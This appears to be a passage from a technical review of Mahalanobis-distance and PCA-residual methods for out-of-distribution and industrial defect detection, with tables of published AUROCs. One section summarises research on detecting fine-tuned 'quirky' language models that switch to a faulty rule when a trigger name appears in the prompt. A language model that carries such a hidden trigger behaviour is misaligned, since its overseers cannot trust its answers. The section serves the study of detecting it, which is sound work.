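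class-conditional, to class k: Σⱼ (tⱼ − mₖⱼ)²

single-Gaussian: Σⱼ tⱼ²/(1 + βⱼ)

Where βⱼ = 0, every class mean is zero in coordinate j, so both sums contain the same term, tⱼ². The two distances are therefore identical along at least d − (K − 1) of the d coordinates, the shared directions. This holds exactly for the estimated matrices, provided that W has an inverse.

| ID data and network | Features | Classes | Shared directions, at least |
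|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 512 | 10 | 503 |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | 640 | 100 | 541 |
| CLINC150, RoBERTa | 768 | 150 | 619 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 1,000 | 1,049 |
| ImageNet, vision transformer | 768 | 1,000 | 0 |

With ten classes, the two distances can differ along only nine of 512 directions, so it is not very surprising that both scored 93.92% in the 2020 test on CIFAR-10 and house numbers. With 1,000 classes in 768 dimensions, they can differ along every direction, though they will still be close along any direction where βⱼ is small.

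The two distances can rank inputs differently even with many shared directions, because a few terms can be very large. For an input at the overall mean along the K − 1 class-separating directions, the class-conditional distance adds a positive penalty unless some class mean lies there too. This penalty is large if the classes are far apart. The single-Gaussian distance adds zero along these directions, compared with K − 1 for an average ID input.

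Such an input has to make up the difference on the shared directions. On CLINC150, it needs 149 extra points from 619 directions, or about 24% more energy than ID utterances have there. On CIFAR-10, it needs nine extra points from 503 directions, or under 2% more.

In 2021, Ren and colleagues compared the two distances on similar-looking images. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and CIFAR-100 as OOD data, the single Gaussian had an AUROC of 83.81% and the class-conditional distance 88.49%. With the datasets swapped, the single Gaussian scored 52.88%, 22 points below the class-conditional distance, even though at least 541 of the 640 directions were shared. The intent classifiers had no such difference, evidently because their OOD utterances deviated enough on the shared directions. Their AUROCs were also close to 100%, which left little room for a gap.

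### Shared does not mean low-variance

A shared direction is one along which the class means coincide. Its variance can be large or small, because whitening sets the within-class variance to one whether it was originally 100 or 0.01.

Suppose two classes of equal size have two uncorrelated features. Feature A has a variance of 100 within each class, and both class means are 0. Feature B has a variance of 0.01 within each class, and the class means are −0.5 and +0.5, so its between-class variance is 0.25 and its total variance is 0.26. A is the shared direction and has by far the larger variance, but only B separates the classes.

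| Input | A | B | Class-conditional distance (squared) | Single-Gaussian distance (squared) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far out along A, at a class mean on B | 30 | 0.5 | 9 + 0 = 9 | 9 + 0.96 = 9.96 |
| Average on A, midway between the classes on B | 0 | 0 | 0 + 25 = 25 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

The two distances nearly agree on the first input, which deviates along a high-variance direction. They disagree completely on the second, which deviates only along a low-variance direction. So when a single Gaussian does as well as one per class, this shows that the detector did not need the class means, but not that the signal was in the low-variance directions.

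In trained classifiers, the class-separating directions often have the most variance, and the RoBERTa measurements allow a rough estimate of how much more they have. The class means on CLINC150 had a length of 19.75, or a squared length of about 390. They were nearly at right angles to one another, so they produce a variance of about 2.6 in each of 149 directions. The average cosine between an utterance and its class mean was 0.96, which puts the squared deviation within a class at about 33, or 0.04 per feature if it spreads evenly over all 768. The class-separating directions then have about 60 times the variance of the others.

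In that network, removing the 149 highest-variance directions is therefore nearly the same as removing the class-separating ones. The partial distances of Podolskiy and colleagues worked well, but their test does not show whether this was because the remaining directions had low variance or because they were unrelated to the classes. Kamoi and Kobayashi's comparison on CIFAR-10 has the same limitation, because the nine high-variance directions they removed from the single-Gaussian distance were also the ones a linear classifier needed.

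### The cancellation in relative Mahalanobis distance

The algebra also gives a precise account of the relative Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts the single-Gaussian distance from the class-conditional one. On the shared directions the two terms are equal and cancel, which leaves

Σⱼ [(tⱼ − mₖⱼ)² − tⱼ²/(1 + βⱼ)]

over the class-separating directions only, of which there are at most K − 1. Ren and colleagues described the cancellation as approximate, because they looked at the principal directions of the within-class covariance, where class-related and class-free variation can mix. In the coordinates above it is exact.

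They derived the score as a likelihood ratio between a Gaussian for class k and a background model, the single Gaussian fitted to all the data. The logarithm of this ratio equals minus half the relative distance, plus a constant that is the same for every input. An input therefore scores as OOD when no class Gaussian gives it a much higher density than the background model does.

Their 2021 simulation shows the sizes involved. It has two classes with means at −1 and +1 along one direction and a standard deviation of 0.25, OOD points at −3 and +3, and 1,023 further directions without any signal. Here βⱼ is 16 for the first direction and 0 (up to sampling error) for the rest, so the average contributions are as follows:

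| Contribution to the squared distance | ID | OOD |
|---|---|---|
| First direction, class-conditional | 1 | 65 |
| First direction, single Gaussian | 1 | 8.5 |
| First direction, relative | 0 | 56.5 |
| Other 1,023 directions, class-conditional or single Gaussian | 1,023 | 1,023 |
| Other 1,023 directions, relative | 0 | 0 |

The noise from the 1,023 other directions, which limited the class-conditional distance to an AUROC of 83.13%, would almost hide the single Gaussian's difference of 7.5, giving an AUROC of about 55%. The relative distance does not have this noise, and it separated the two groups perfectly.

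So where the relative distance beats the class-conditional one, the gain comes mainly from dropping the shared directions. The score also subtracts something on the class-separating directions, 8.5 out of 65 in this example, which is minor when the classes are far apart but can matter when βⱼ is small. With 1,000 classes in 768 dimensions, no direction has to cancel, and the relative distance may only reweight the directions.

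Ren and colleagues also tried the relative distance on two problems outside vision. One was CLINC150, with the language model BERT. The other was DNA, with ten kinds of bacteria as ID classes and 60 others as OOD. These are the 2021 AUROCs, before and after fine-tuning on the ID classes:

| ID data and network | Class-conditional (%) | Relative (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLINC150, BERT, pretrained only | 75.48 | 91.98 |
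| CLINC150, BERT, fine-tuned | 97.92 | 97.62 |
| DNA, BERT, pretrained only | 48.46 | 60.36 |
| DNA, BERT, fine-tuned | 55.87 | 72.04 |

In the pretrained BERT, dropping the 619 or more shared directions improved OOD detection on CLINC150 by 16.5 points. After fine-tuning, the same step made almost no difference. Ren and colleagues conjectured that fine-tuning turns most features into ones that distinguish ID from OOD inputs. This can't mean that most directions separate the intents, because 150 class means span at most 149 dimensions.

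Fine-tuning may have pushed OOD utterances so far out along the class-separating directions that noise in the other directions no longer mattered, or it may have made the shared directions informative as well. The relative distance reaches 97.62%, so the class-separating directions are enough by themselves. The success of the partial distances in Podolskiy and colleagues' tests suggests that the other directions are nearly enough too, at least in RoBERTa.

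The DNA results are stronger evidence against the low-variance account. With ten classes, the relative distance uses at most nine directions, yet it did 12 to 16 points better than the full distance. On a convolutional network for the same data, the full distance's AUROC also fell from 66.19% after 50,000 training steps to 53.10% after 500,000, while test accuracy rose from 82.20% to 85.71%. The relative distance improved along with accuracy, then levelled off.

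### Scoring the two parts separately

The relative distance keeps the class-separating directions and discards the others. *WDiscOOD* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) keeps both and scores them separately. It whitens the features with the within-class covariance, then applies linear discriminant analysis, which finds the directions with the largest ratio of between-class to within-class variance. In the notation used here, these are the coordinates with the largest βⱼ.

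Along these directions, the score uses the distance to the nearest class mean. Along the others, it uses the distance to the overall mean, as with a single Gaussian. The score is a weighted sum of the two distances.

They tested on ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes, with six OOD datasets. For ResNet-50, which has 2,048 features, they kept 1,000 class-separating directions. Since the class means span at most 999 dimensions, the remaining 1,048 are shared directions, up to a small adjustment that Chen and colleagues made for numerical stability. For a vision transformer with 768 features they kept 500, so the remaining 268 are merely the directions that separate the classes least. The 2023 averages over the six OOD datasets were:

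| Score | ResNet-50 AUROC (%) | ResNet-50 FPR95 (%) | Transformer AUROC (%) | Transformer FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-conditional Mahalanobis | 86.64 | 53.20 | 94.27 | 27.22 |
| Remaining directions only | 86.56 | 53.74 | 93.72 | 30.35 |
| Both parts, weighted | 87.23 | 49.85 | 94.44 | 26.38 |
| Residual of a principal subspace | 84.01 | 56.72 | 92.44 | 34.59 |

On ResNet-50, the directions without class separation matched the full Mahalanobis distance almost exactly. The weighted combination improved on it by only 0.6 points of AUROC, and by 0.2 points on the transformer.

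The averages combine OOD datasets with opposite results. On ResNet-50, the class-separating part had a lower FPR95 than the remaining part on SUN and Places, which contain scenes, and on iNaturalist, which contains plants and animals. The remaining part did better on Textures, which contains surfaces and patterns, and on two sets of objects from outside the ImageNet classes. The most useful directions for detection therefore depend on the OOD data as well as on the network.

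The last row of the table is for the residual of a principal subspace, which consists of the directions with the least variance. Its score did worse on both networks than the score that uses the directions with the least class separation, but only the class-separation score uses whitening. Whitening beforehand raised the AUROC of the combined score on ResNet-50 from 81.17% to 87.23% in the same 2023 experiments. That gain is larger than the 2.6-point gap between the two residual scores, so the gap may come from whitening rather than the choice of directions.

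Chen and colleagues also varied the number of class-separating directions between 10 and 2,000. Detection improved in both parts as the number grew, then levelled off. The remaining part probably improved as it lost directions because it measures distance from the overall mean in coordinates whitened by W. Each class-separating direction left in it adds 1 + βⱼ on average to an ID input's squared distance, which makes ordinary inputs look unusual.

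### A single Gaussian on the activations of a language model

Some uses of the Mahalanobis distance have no obvious classes. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) wanted to detect when a language model switches to a different way of answering. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on question sets covering topics such as arithmetic, city populations, and the sentiment of texts. The models were trained to answer correctly when a prompt contained a name from one group, such as "Alice", and to follow a fixed but faulty rule when it contained a name from another group, such as "Bob".

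Johnston and colleagues fitted the detector only on easy questions with four Alice-like names. For each layer, they computed the mean and covariance of the activations and used the single-Gaussian distance as the score. They then tested the detector on hard questions with names that were not in the training data. This task is harder than ordinary OOD detection because the normal test prompts also differ from the training data, and the detector has to distinguish the Bob-like prompts from them.

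The average AUROC was 81.6% on Mistral and 74.1% on Llama, but results differed sharply between tasks. On Llama, the distance's AUROC averaged over 90% across layers for addition, subtraction, multiplication and squaring. It averaged 50.4% for the population questions and 53.2% for sentiment, although the model had learned both behaviours on these two tasks. Some question sets were also badly unbalanced. In the science questions, over 99% of the correct answers were "true" in the easy set and "false" in the hard set, and the distance scored below chance on both models.

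Johnston and colleagues mention a variant that uses only the directions with the most variance. An earlier research update on the Mistral models by EleutherAI, the organisation behind the project, has the numbers, with scores combined across layers:

| Question set | All directions (%) | Highest-variance directions only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Addition | 100.0 | 99.0 |
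| Modular addition | 100.0 | 93.4 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 98.8 | 75.4 |
| Whether one statement follows from another | 56.8 | 67.3 |
| Average over all question sets | 87.1 | 79.6 |

The lower-variance directions helped on average, and they added 23 points on the hemisphere questions. But on the questions about whether one statement follows from another, leaving them out was better by about ten points. The same pattern appears in Ren and colleagues' simulation, where directions without signal obscure those with signal. EleutherAI did not test the low-variance directions alone or compare equal numbers of high- and low-variance directions, so the average advantage could again reflect the number of directions.

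The detector did better when it could also use the unlabelled test prompts. It could then find the directions in which these prompts varied more than the trusted ones, and a score that gave those directions extra weight averaged 93.6% on Mistral. This supports the view that the useful directions are those in which the anomalies deviate, regardless of how much the training data varies along them.

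In a second update, EleutherAI replaced Llama's raw activations with the outputs of two models trained on them. One was a normalising flow, which transforms the activations towards a simple distribution, and the other was a sparse autoencoder, which represents them with a small number of active features. Both performed about as well as the Mahalanobis distance on the raw activations.

Johnston and colleagues also ran preliminary tests with a simplified relative Mahalanobis distance, but dropped it because it did worse than the plain distance. This is only weak evidence about Ren and colleagues' version, which needs class labels to determine which directions cancel.

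## Industrial defect images: the smallest components of pretrained features

The CIFAR-10 and intent classifiers were trained on the ID classes. This is rarely possible in factory inspection, because a manufacturer usually has many photographs of good parts, few of defective ones, and no classes to train on. Researchers therefore often take features from a network pretrained on other images.

In *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features* (2020), Rippel, Mertens and Merhof tested the Mahalanobis distance on MVTec AD, a public collection of photographs of 15 product categories, from bottles and screws to leather and carpet. Each category has a training set of defect-free images and a test set that also includes images of defects such as scratches, dents and missing pieces.

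### One Gaussian per product

Their main backbone was EfficientNet-B4, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, which they left unchanged. They ran the defect-free images through it, extracted features at nine depths, or levels, and averaged the features at each level over the whole image. Level 7, for instance, gives 272 numbers per image. For each category and level, they computed a mean and a covariance matrix, and they scored a test image by its Mahalanobis distance to that mean. A category has about 240 training images on average, too few for a covariance matrix of 272 features to be invertible, so they used shrinkage, which mixes in a multiple of the identity matrix.

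They compared this single-Gaussian distance with two simpler ones. The first was the Euclidean distance to the mean. The second divides each feature's deviation by that feature's own standard deviation but ignores correlations between features. These are the 2020 AUROCs (%), averaged over the 15 categories:

| Features | Euclidean | Per-feature scaling | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 5 | 62.6 | 66.1 | 82.1 |
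| Level 7 | 82.9 | 85.1 | 96.7 |
| Level 9 | 83.3 | 87.8 | 93.1 |
| Sum over all nine levels | 75.3 | 79.5 | 94.8 |

At level 7, rescaling each feature separately gained only 2.2 points, and accounting for correlations gained another 11.6. The useful low-variance directions must therefore be mostly combinations of features rather than single features with low variance.

Suppose two features each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.99. The variance is 1.99 along the direction of their sum and 0.01 along the direction of their difference. An input one unit above the mean on the first feature and one unit below it on the second has a squared distance of 2 with per-feature scaling, which is exactly the average for the training data. Its squared Mahalanobis distance is 200, because the two features almost always rise and fall together.

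In their main result, Rippel and colleagues (2020) reached a mean AUROC of 95.8% by summing the distances from all nine levels, keeping only low-variance directions, and adding randomly altered copies of the images to the training sets. The best earlier method they list had reached 85.5%. Level 7 alone did better than the sum in the table, but identifying it as the best level requires test images with defects. As an upper bound, they also fine-tuned EfficientNet-B4 on images of real defects and reached 96.3%.

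### Keeping only the largest or the smallest directions

Rippel and colleagues then tested which directions the distance needs, using partial distances of two kinds. Ordinary principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the directions with the most variance, here until they hold 99% or 95% of the total. What they call negated PCA does the reverse. It keeps the directions with the least variance, which together hold only 1%, 0.1% or 0.01% of the total. The 2020 AUROCs (%) were:

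| Directions kept | Level 7 | Level 9 | Sum over all nine levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 96.7 | 93.1 | 94.8 |
| Largest, holding 99% of the variance | 93.4 | 91.3 | 89.6 |
| Largest, holding 95% | 87.1 | 88.6 | 82.2 |
| Smallest, holding 1% | 96.1 | 93.3 | 95.6 |
| Smallest, holding 0.1% | 94.5 | 91.2 | 95.5 |
| Smallest, holding 0.01% | 89.6 | 86.3 | 94.0 |

The 99% and 1% cuts split the features into two complementary parts. The part with 1% of the variance did about as well as the full distance, while the part with 99% did worse at all nine levels. But as in the CIFAR-10 test, the two parts may contain very different numbers of directions.

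The 0.01% cut is better evidence, because at level 7 it kept only 15.6 of the 272 directions on average. Rippel and colleagues reported in 2020 that these directions reached 89.6%, which beats both the Euclidean distance on all 272 and the largest directions that hold 95% of the variance. They did not report how many directions that 95% set contained. If it was more than 16, which seems likely, the smallest directions were more useful per direction. At level 9 the smallest directions did worse than the largest, with 86.3% against 88.6%.

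They concluded that the low-variance directions are crucial for finding defects. The table supports a weaker claim, that these directions are nearly sufficient and that leaving them out worsens detection, because the high-variance part still reached 93.4% at level 7.

In 2020, negated PCA also raised the average AUROC over the 15 categories from 95.2% to 95.8%, but most of the gain came from metal grids. Their AUROC rose from 81.7% to 89.7%, which accounts for 8.0 of the 9.7 points gained when the changes in all 15 categories are added together. Of the other 14 categories, seven improved slightly, four got slightly worse and three stayed the same.

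### The cost in false alarms

A Gaussian also offers a way to set the detection threshold without any defective images. If the features really are Gaussian, the squared distance of a normal image follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per direction. A user can choose an acceptable false-alarm rate and read the threshold off that distribution. Rippel and colleagues tried this on level 7 of EfficientNet-B0, a smaller network with 192 features at that level, again with altered copies of the training images. Their 2020 results (%) were:

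| | Largest directions (99% of variance) | All directions | Smallest directions (1% of variance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, target 31.7% | 17.9 | 30.4 | 47.4 |
| False alarms, target 4.6% | 10.1 | 19.3 | 29.8 |
| False alarms, target 0.3% | 5.8 | 13.5 | 18.9 |
| Defects caught, target 0.3% | 66.1 | 80.2 | 83.2 |
| AUROC | 90.3 | 93.2 | 93.7 |

The low-variance directions catch more defects but also raise more false alarms. The false alarms are partly due to a selection effect. PCA finds the directions in which the training images vary least, and new images of good parts will usually vary more in those directions. The estimated variance is therefore too small, and dividing by it makes ordinary images look unusual.

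The effect is large when there are few images. For Gaussian features with a covariance matrix estimated from n images and no shrinkage, the average squared distance of a new normal image in D dimensions is

D (n² − 1) / (n (n − D − 2))

and not D. With 192 features and 242 images this gives about 968 instead of 192, while the chi-squared threshold for 0.3% false alarms is about 250. Shrinkage reduces the problem but did not solve it. Without the altered copies, the 0.3% target produced false alarms on 99.8% of the good parts in 2020. EfficientNet-B4 had more features and a higher AUROC, 97.1%, but even with the copies it raised false alarms on 44.7% of the good parts at the same target.

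None of this affects AUROC, which depends only on how the images rank. Setting the threshold on held-out photographs of good parts avoids most of the trouble. Another remedy is to change the features. *Transfer Learning Gaussian Anomaly Detection by Fine-tuning Representations* (2021) argues that fine-tuning should alter exactly the feature combinations in which normal images look most anomalous, so that the data fit the Gaussian better.

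### Why an outside network might help

Rippel and colleagues also proposed an explanation for why pretrained features are useful. Training only on photographs of good parts encourages a network to encode how those parts differ from one another. It does little to encourage the network to encode directions in which good parts do not vary, and defects may well lie in those directions. A network trained on ImageNet to distinguish a thousand kinds of object already has features for many textures and shapes that never occur on, say, a good bottle. These features barely vary across good bottles, but a crack may change them.

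In a 2020 comparison, an autoencoder trained from scratch on defect-free parts reached an AUROC of 81.8%, far below the Mahalanobis distance on pretrained features. This result doesn't isolate the cause of the gap, because the autoencoder also had a different architecture and scored errors in pixels. A one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the normal data, reached only 78.1% on the same EfficientNet-B4 features that the Mahalanobis distance used. So having the features is not enough, and the score must also give weight to directions in which normal images hardly vary. The support vector machine's kernel depends on Euclidean distances, which mostly reflect the high-variance directions.

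If this explanation is right, ImageNet images should vary substantially along the directions in which bottles barely vary. Rippel and colleagues did not test this. If ImageNet images hardly vary along those directions either, the network did not learn them for telling objects apart, and they must be useful for another reason.

Directions had low variance on CIFAR-10 for a different reason. Kamoi and Kobayashi's network had trained on the ten ID classes themselves, so its low-variance directions did little to separate those classes. On MVTec AD, low variance means only that photographs of one product resemble one another along a direction, which might still be essential for telling a bottle from a vase.

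The product data also avoid the overlap between high-variance and class-separating directions that made the classifier results hard to interpret. A single product category contains no classes, so being unrelated to the classes cannot explain why the low-variance directions succeeded on MVTec AD in 2020.

The explanation probably does not cover both cases. The CIFAR-10 network never saw outside images, yet its low-variance directions still detected house numbers. The low-variance directions of Kamoi and Kobayashi's 2020 autoencoder, which was trained only on handwritten digits, also detected pictures of clothing. So networks can acquire useful low-variance directions from normal data alone. But clothing differs from digits far more than a scratched metal nut differs from an intact one, so training on outside images may be needed only to detect subtle, near-OOD differences.

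### Choosing how many directions to keep

Negated PCA requires choosing how many low-variance directions to keep, and a factory without defective images cannot use AUROC to choose. Jiang, Bertoldo and Decencière (2023), in *Heuristic Hyperparameter Choice for Image Anomaly Detection*, looked for a rule that needs no defective images. At each level of EfficientNet-B4, they computed the AUROC for every possible number of directions, adding them in order of increasing eigenvalue. Using only some of the directions often gave the best AUROC.

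They then compared three rules with these curves. One looks at the ratios of neighbouring eigenvalues. It followed the AUROC well for some categories, including tile and zipper, but kept too many directions for others, such as carpet and grid. (With the eigenvalues in increasing order, as the paper has them, the printed formula selects the two neighbours that are most nearly equal, not the largest jump, so the order may be a misprint.)

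Another rule tests whether the training data along each whitened direction follow a normal distribution, and picks the cutoff from the average result. In 2023, its cutoff was close to the best one for carpet and tile but far off for the other categories.

The last rule measures how much the distance rises when artificial defects are pasted onto the good images. On hazelnuts, the rate of change of this rise with respect to the number of directions tracked the AUROC well at five levels. Jiang and colleagues considered this rule the most promising, although none of the rules fitted perfectly and four others failed badly. Its promise makes sense because it is the only one of the three that uses information about defects, even if artificial, and a covariance matrix of good parts contains no information about how defects deviate.

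In 2023 Gula and Bertoldo searched for the best set of directions and recorded the order in which the search picked them. For bottles and tiles, the order resembled that of ordinary PCA, with the largest variance first. For most other products the order looked random, and they concluded that a direction's variance has no relation to its usefulness.

In Gula and Bertoldo's search, the AUROC typically rose, stayed level, and then fell as the last directions were added. When they replaced those last directions with pure noise in a simulation, the AUROC fell more slowly. They took this to mean that some directions are actively misleading. But part of the effect comes from the method itself, because the search adds last the directions that happen to do worst on those particular test images.

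### From whole images to patches

Current detectors usually score small patches of an image, which suits small defects. *SubspaceAD* (Lendering, Akdag and Bondarev, 2026) uses DINOv2, a large image model trained without labels, to compute 1,536 features for each patch of 14 by 14 pixels. It needs one to four photographs of a good part, each rotated at random 30 times to produce more patches, and no further training.

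They fit a single PCA to all these patches and take the directions that hold 99% of the variance as the principal subspace. The score of a new patch is the squared length of its residual, and the image score is the average of the highest 1% of patch scores.

With one good image per category, *SubspaceAD* reached an image-level AUROC of 97.1% on MVTec AD and 93.2% on VisA, another set of industrial photographs. With four images, it reached 98.0% and 94.7%. Rippel and colleagues reached 95.8% on MVTec AD in 2020 using whole training sets, but the newer result is partly due to a much stronger backbone and to scoring patches.

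When Lendering and colleagues varied the share of variance in the principal subspace between 95% and 99%, the image-level AUROC changed by at most 0.4 points. These results show that a residual with 1% to 5% of the variance is enough for good detection. At 100%, the AUROC fell to between 35% and 46%, below chance. Lendering and colleagues take the experiment as confirmation that anomalies lie mainly in the residual, but the drop at 100% is not evidence of where defects deviate. A subspace with all the variance leaves no residual apart from rounding errors and whatever the training patches did not span, so the score would collapse at that setting for almost any data.

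Pröll and Hegenbart (2026), in *One Subspace Is Not Enough*, point out that a single principal subspace fitted to all patches can miss defects. On a circuit board, solder and printed text vary in different ways, and the subspace must include both kinds of variation, so a solder defect goes unnoticed if it deviates in a way that is normal for text. They sort the patches into up to 128 clusters of similar patches, fit a PCA to each, and score a new patch by its smallest residual. The single subspace needed about 940 directions to hold 99% of the variance, while the cluster subspaces needed a median of about 312.

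With DINOv2 features, the method raised the image-level AUROC over *SubspaceAD* by 1.2 points on MVTec AD, 1.4 on VisA and 1.8 on a third dataset, averaged over tests with one, two and four good images. The gains came from circuit boards (2.8 points) and pictures of several objects (2.0 points). On pictures of single objects, its AUROC was 0.7 points lower than that of *SubspaceAD*.

They also took the method apart on VisA, and this bears on whether per-class Gaussians are worth fitting. With four good images, the change in AUROC relative to *SubspaceAD* was:

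| Version | Change (points) |
|---|---|
| Separate mean and separate subspace for each cluster | +1.19 |
| Separate means, one shared subspace | −0.01 |
| One shared mean, separate subspaces | +1.38 |
| Separate means and subspaces, patches assigned to clusters at random | +0.74 |

Giving each cluster its own directions of variation helped, and the class-conditional Mahalanobis distance does not do this. The separate means contributed nothing, which agrees with the earlier finding that a single Gaussian often does as well as one mean per class with a shared covariance. More than half the gain also appeared with random clusters, so some of it comes from having more subspaces to choose from. Whether a direction has low variance thus depends on the patches used to measure it, and a direction with high variance over a whole circuit board can have almost none within the solder.

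### The claim for high-variance units

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Anomaly Knowledge Excavation*, take the opposite position for vision-language models, which learn to match images with descriptions. They argue that features with almost no variance on normal images are either dormant or background noise. In their view, defects show up in the features that vary a lot, because these describe the structure of the normal object, which a defect disrupts.

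One detector uses features from the vision-language model CLIP. It measures each feature's variance over all patches of 64 normal images and keeps the 100 features with the highest variance. It scores a test patch by its angle to the nearest normal patch, using only those 100 features, and combines this with a score for how well the patch matches a text description of a damaged object. Its image-level AUROC on MVTec AD was 94.7%.

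Li and colleagues directly compare these 100 features only with 100 random ones. The random features reached 81.6% on whole images and 78.5% at locating defects, where the selected features reached 93.7%. When they varied the number of features, performance peaked at 100 and fell from 150 on. These results are good evidence that, for their score, high-variance features are better than average ones. But they never tested the features with the lowest variance, so the part of their claim that contradicts Rippel and colleagues is an assumption.

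The score would also make that test unfair, because the angle between two raw feature vectors depends mostly on the features with large values. Suppose a feature has a standard deviation of 0.01 on normal patches and a scratch moves it by 0.1. That shift is ten standard deviations and adds 100 to a squared Mahalanobis distance, but it barely changes the angle when other features normally vary by whole units. Rippel and colleagues found in 2020 that some features of another network, ResNet, were dormant, meaning zero on all normal images. This often made per-feature scaling fail, because it divides by the standard deviation. They did not report whether defects switched those features on.

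Li and colleagues rank single features, while Rippel and colleagues rank principal directions, which are combinations of features. In the example with two features correlated at 0.99, both features have high variance and would rank in a top 100, but the direction in which they differ has almost none. A defect that breaks such a correlation is a low-variance deviation within high-variance features. Both groups could therefore be right about their own measurements. Settling the matter for vision-language models would require computing the principal directions of CLIP's features, rescaling them to equal variance, and comparing equal numbers of the directions that originally had the highest and lowest variance.

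## Reconstruction error from a principal subspace

The residual that Lendering and colleagues measured on patches of industrial photographs can also be used to score the features of an ordinary classifier. Computing it doesn't require class labels or inverting a covariance matrix.

1. Run the training set through the network, average the feature vectors to get the mean μ, and subtract μ from each of them.
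2. Compute the covariance matrix of the centred features, and collect the q eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues as the columns of a matrix V.
3. Project a new feature vector z onto these directions, which gives the q coordinates Vᵀ(z − μ).
4. Map the coordinates back to the full feature space, which gives VVᵀ(z − μ).
5. Score the input by the length of what the round trip lost, e(z) = ‖(z − μ) − VVᵀ(z − μ)‖.

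Because the columns of V are orthonormal, the squared error equals ‖z − μ‖² − ‖Vᵀ(z − μ)‖², which is the sum of yᵢ² over all directions after the first q. A program can therefore skip the fourth step and subtract one squared length from the other.

Usually, q is the smallest number of directions that together account for a set share of the variance, often 90% or more. The example with variances 100, 1 and 0.01 shows the effect of changing q. The ID input below has the typical deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. Input A deviates by 0.5 instead of 0.1 along the third direction, and input B by 3 instead of 1 along the second.

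| q | Squared error, ID | Squared error, A | Squared error, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 101.01 | 101.25 | 109.01 |
| 1 | 1.01 | 1.25 | 9.01 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With q = 0 the error is the Euclidean distance to the mean. Both A and B are hard to distinguish from ID data because of ordinary variation along the first direction, where the squared deviation of Gaussian ID data has a standard deviation of about 141. With q = 2 input A stands out, but B has the same error as the ID input because its unusual deviation lies inside the principal subspace. With q = 3 the error is zero for every input.

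Reconstruction error mostly reflects the directions just outside the principal subspace, because they have the most variance of those left out. Some detectors for medical images whiten the residual to correct for this.

### Feature reconstruction error

Ndiour, Ahuja and Tickoo (2020), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection With Subspace Techniques And Probabilistic Modeling Of Features*, called the score feature reconstruction error. They started from the observation that features occupy only part of the feature space. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the 512 features of the outermost layer they tested formed a data matrix of rank 85, and 29 directions accounted for 99.5% of the variance.

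They fitted a separate principal subspace to each class, because classes can form separate clusters that spread in different directions. To choose the share of variance to keep, they used TinyImageNet as a stand-in for unknown OOD data. The 2020 AUROCs (%) at the outermost layer were:

| ID data and network | OOD data | Class-conditional Mahalanobis | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | SVHN | 95.2 | 96.7 |
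| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | LSUN | 95.1 | 95.3 |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | SVHN | 73.6 | 76.8 |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | LSUN | 90.6 | 92.8 |
| SVHN, ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 92.3 | 96.0 |
| SVHN, ResNet-20 | LSUN | 92.5 | 96.0 |

The reconstruction error did better than the Mahalanobis distance in all six pairings, by up to 3.7 points. The low rank of the feature covariance may be part of the reason. On the CIFAR-10 network, the training features do not vary in 427 directions. The usual pseudoinverse discards an input's deviation in those directions, while the reconstruction error includes it.

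The advantage disappears deeper in the networks. The reconstruction error beat the Mahalanobis distance in 11 of the 20 combinations of layer and dataset in the 2020 paper. At one middle layer of the CIFAR-10 network, it scored 48.5% on SVHN, about chance, while the Mahalanobis distance reached 86.4%.

Ndiour and colleagues also tried kernel PCA with a Gaussian kernel, which finds principal directions after a nonlinear transformation of the features. In the same 2020 test it raised the 48.5% to 92.4%, but at the outermost layer it lowered the AUROC on SVHN from 96.7% to 93.9%. They took this as a sign that features near the output are close to Gaussian and features farther from it are not.

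Ndiour, Ahuja and Tickoo (2022), in *Subspace Modeling for Fast Out-of-Distribution and Anomaly Detection*, presented the reconstruction error as a computationally light replacement for density models such as the Mahalanobis distance. They argued this from the kind of operations involved and gave no timings. With d features, applying an inverse covariance matrix takes about d² multiplications, and projecting onto q directions takes about qd. For 512 features and one subspace of 29 directions, that is about 262,000 multiplications against 15,000. If the detector has to try ten class subspaces, projection saves less than half of the multiplications.

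For a ResNet-50 with 2,048 features and q = 256, the Mahalanobis distance takes 4.2 million multiplications per image and the reconstruction error takes 0.5 million. The network takes about 4 billion, so the choice between the two scores hardly affects the running time. The subspaces need little data. In 2022 Ndiour and colleagues fitted them on as little as 20% of the training images, and in most cases the AUROC fell by less than one point.

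They also tested defect detection, with one principal subspace per product and features from a single layer of EfficientNet-B5. Their 2022 average on MVTec AD was 98.4%, against 99.1% for PatchCore, a method that stores features of defect-free patches for comparison. On a dataset of magnetic tiles, reconstruction error scored 99.2% and PatchCore 97.9%. Their MVTec AD average is higher than Rippel and colleagues' 2020 result with the Mahalanobis distance, but the two studies used different networks and layers, so the gap is weak evidence about which weighting is better.

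### Why the plain error fails on ImageNet

On ImageNet the plain error does much worse. *Revisit PCA-based technique for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) kept 256 of the 2,048 directions of a ResNet-50 and found that the errors of ImageNet images overlapped almost completely with those of images from four OOD datasets. *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2024) measured an average AUROC of 57.46% for the plain error on the same four datasets.

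Guan and colleagues traced the problem to the length of the feature vectors. They wrote the error as

e(z) = ‖z − μ‖ · sin θ

where θ is the angle between z − μ and its projection onto the principal subspace. The angle was larger for OOD images, as one would hope. But the length ‖z − μ‖ was larger for ID images, because their features varied more, and the two effects cancelled.

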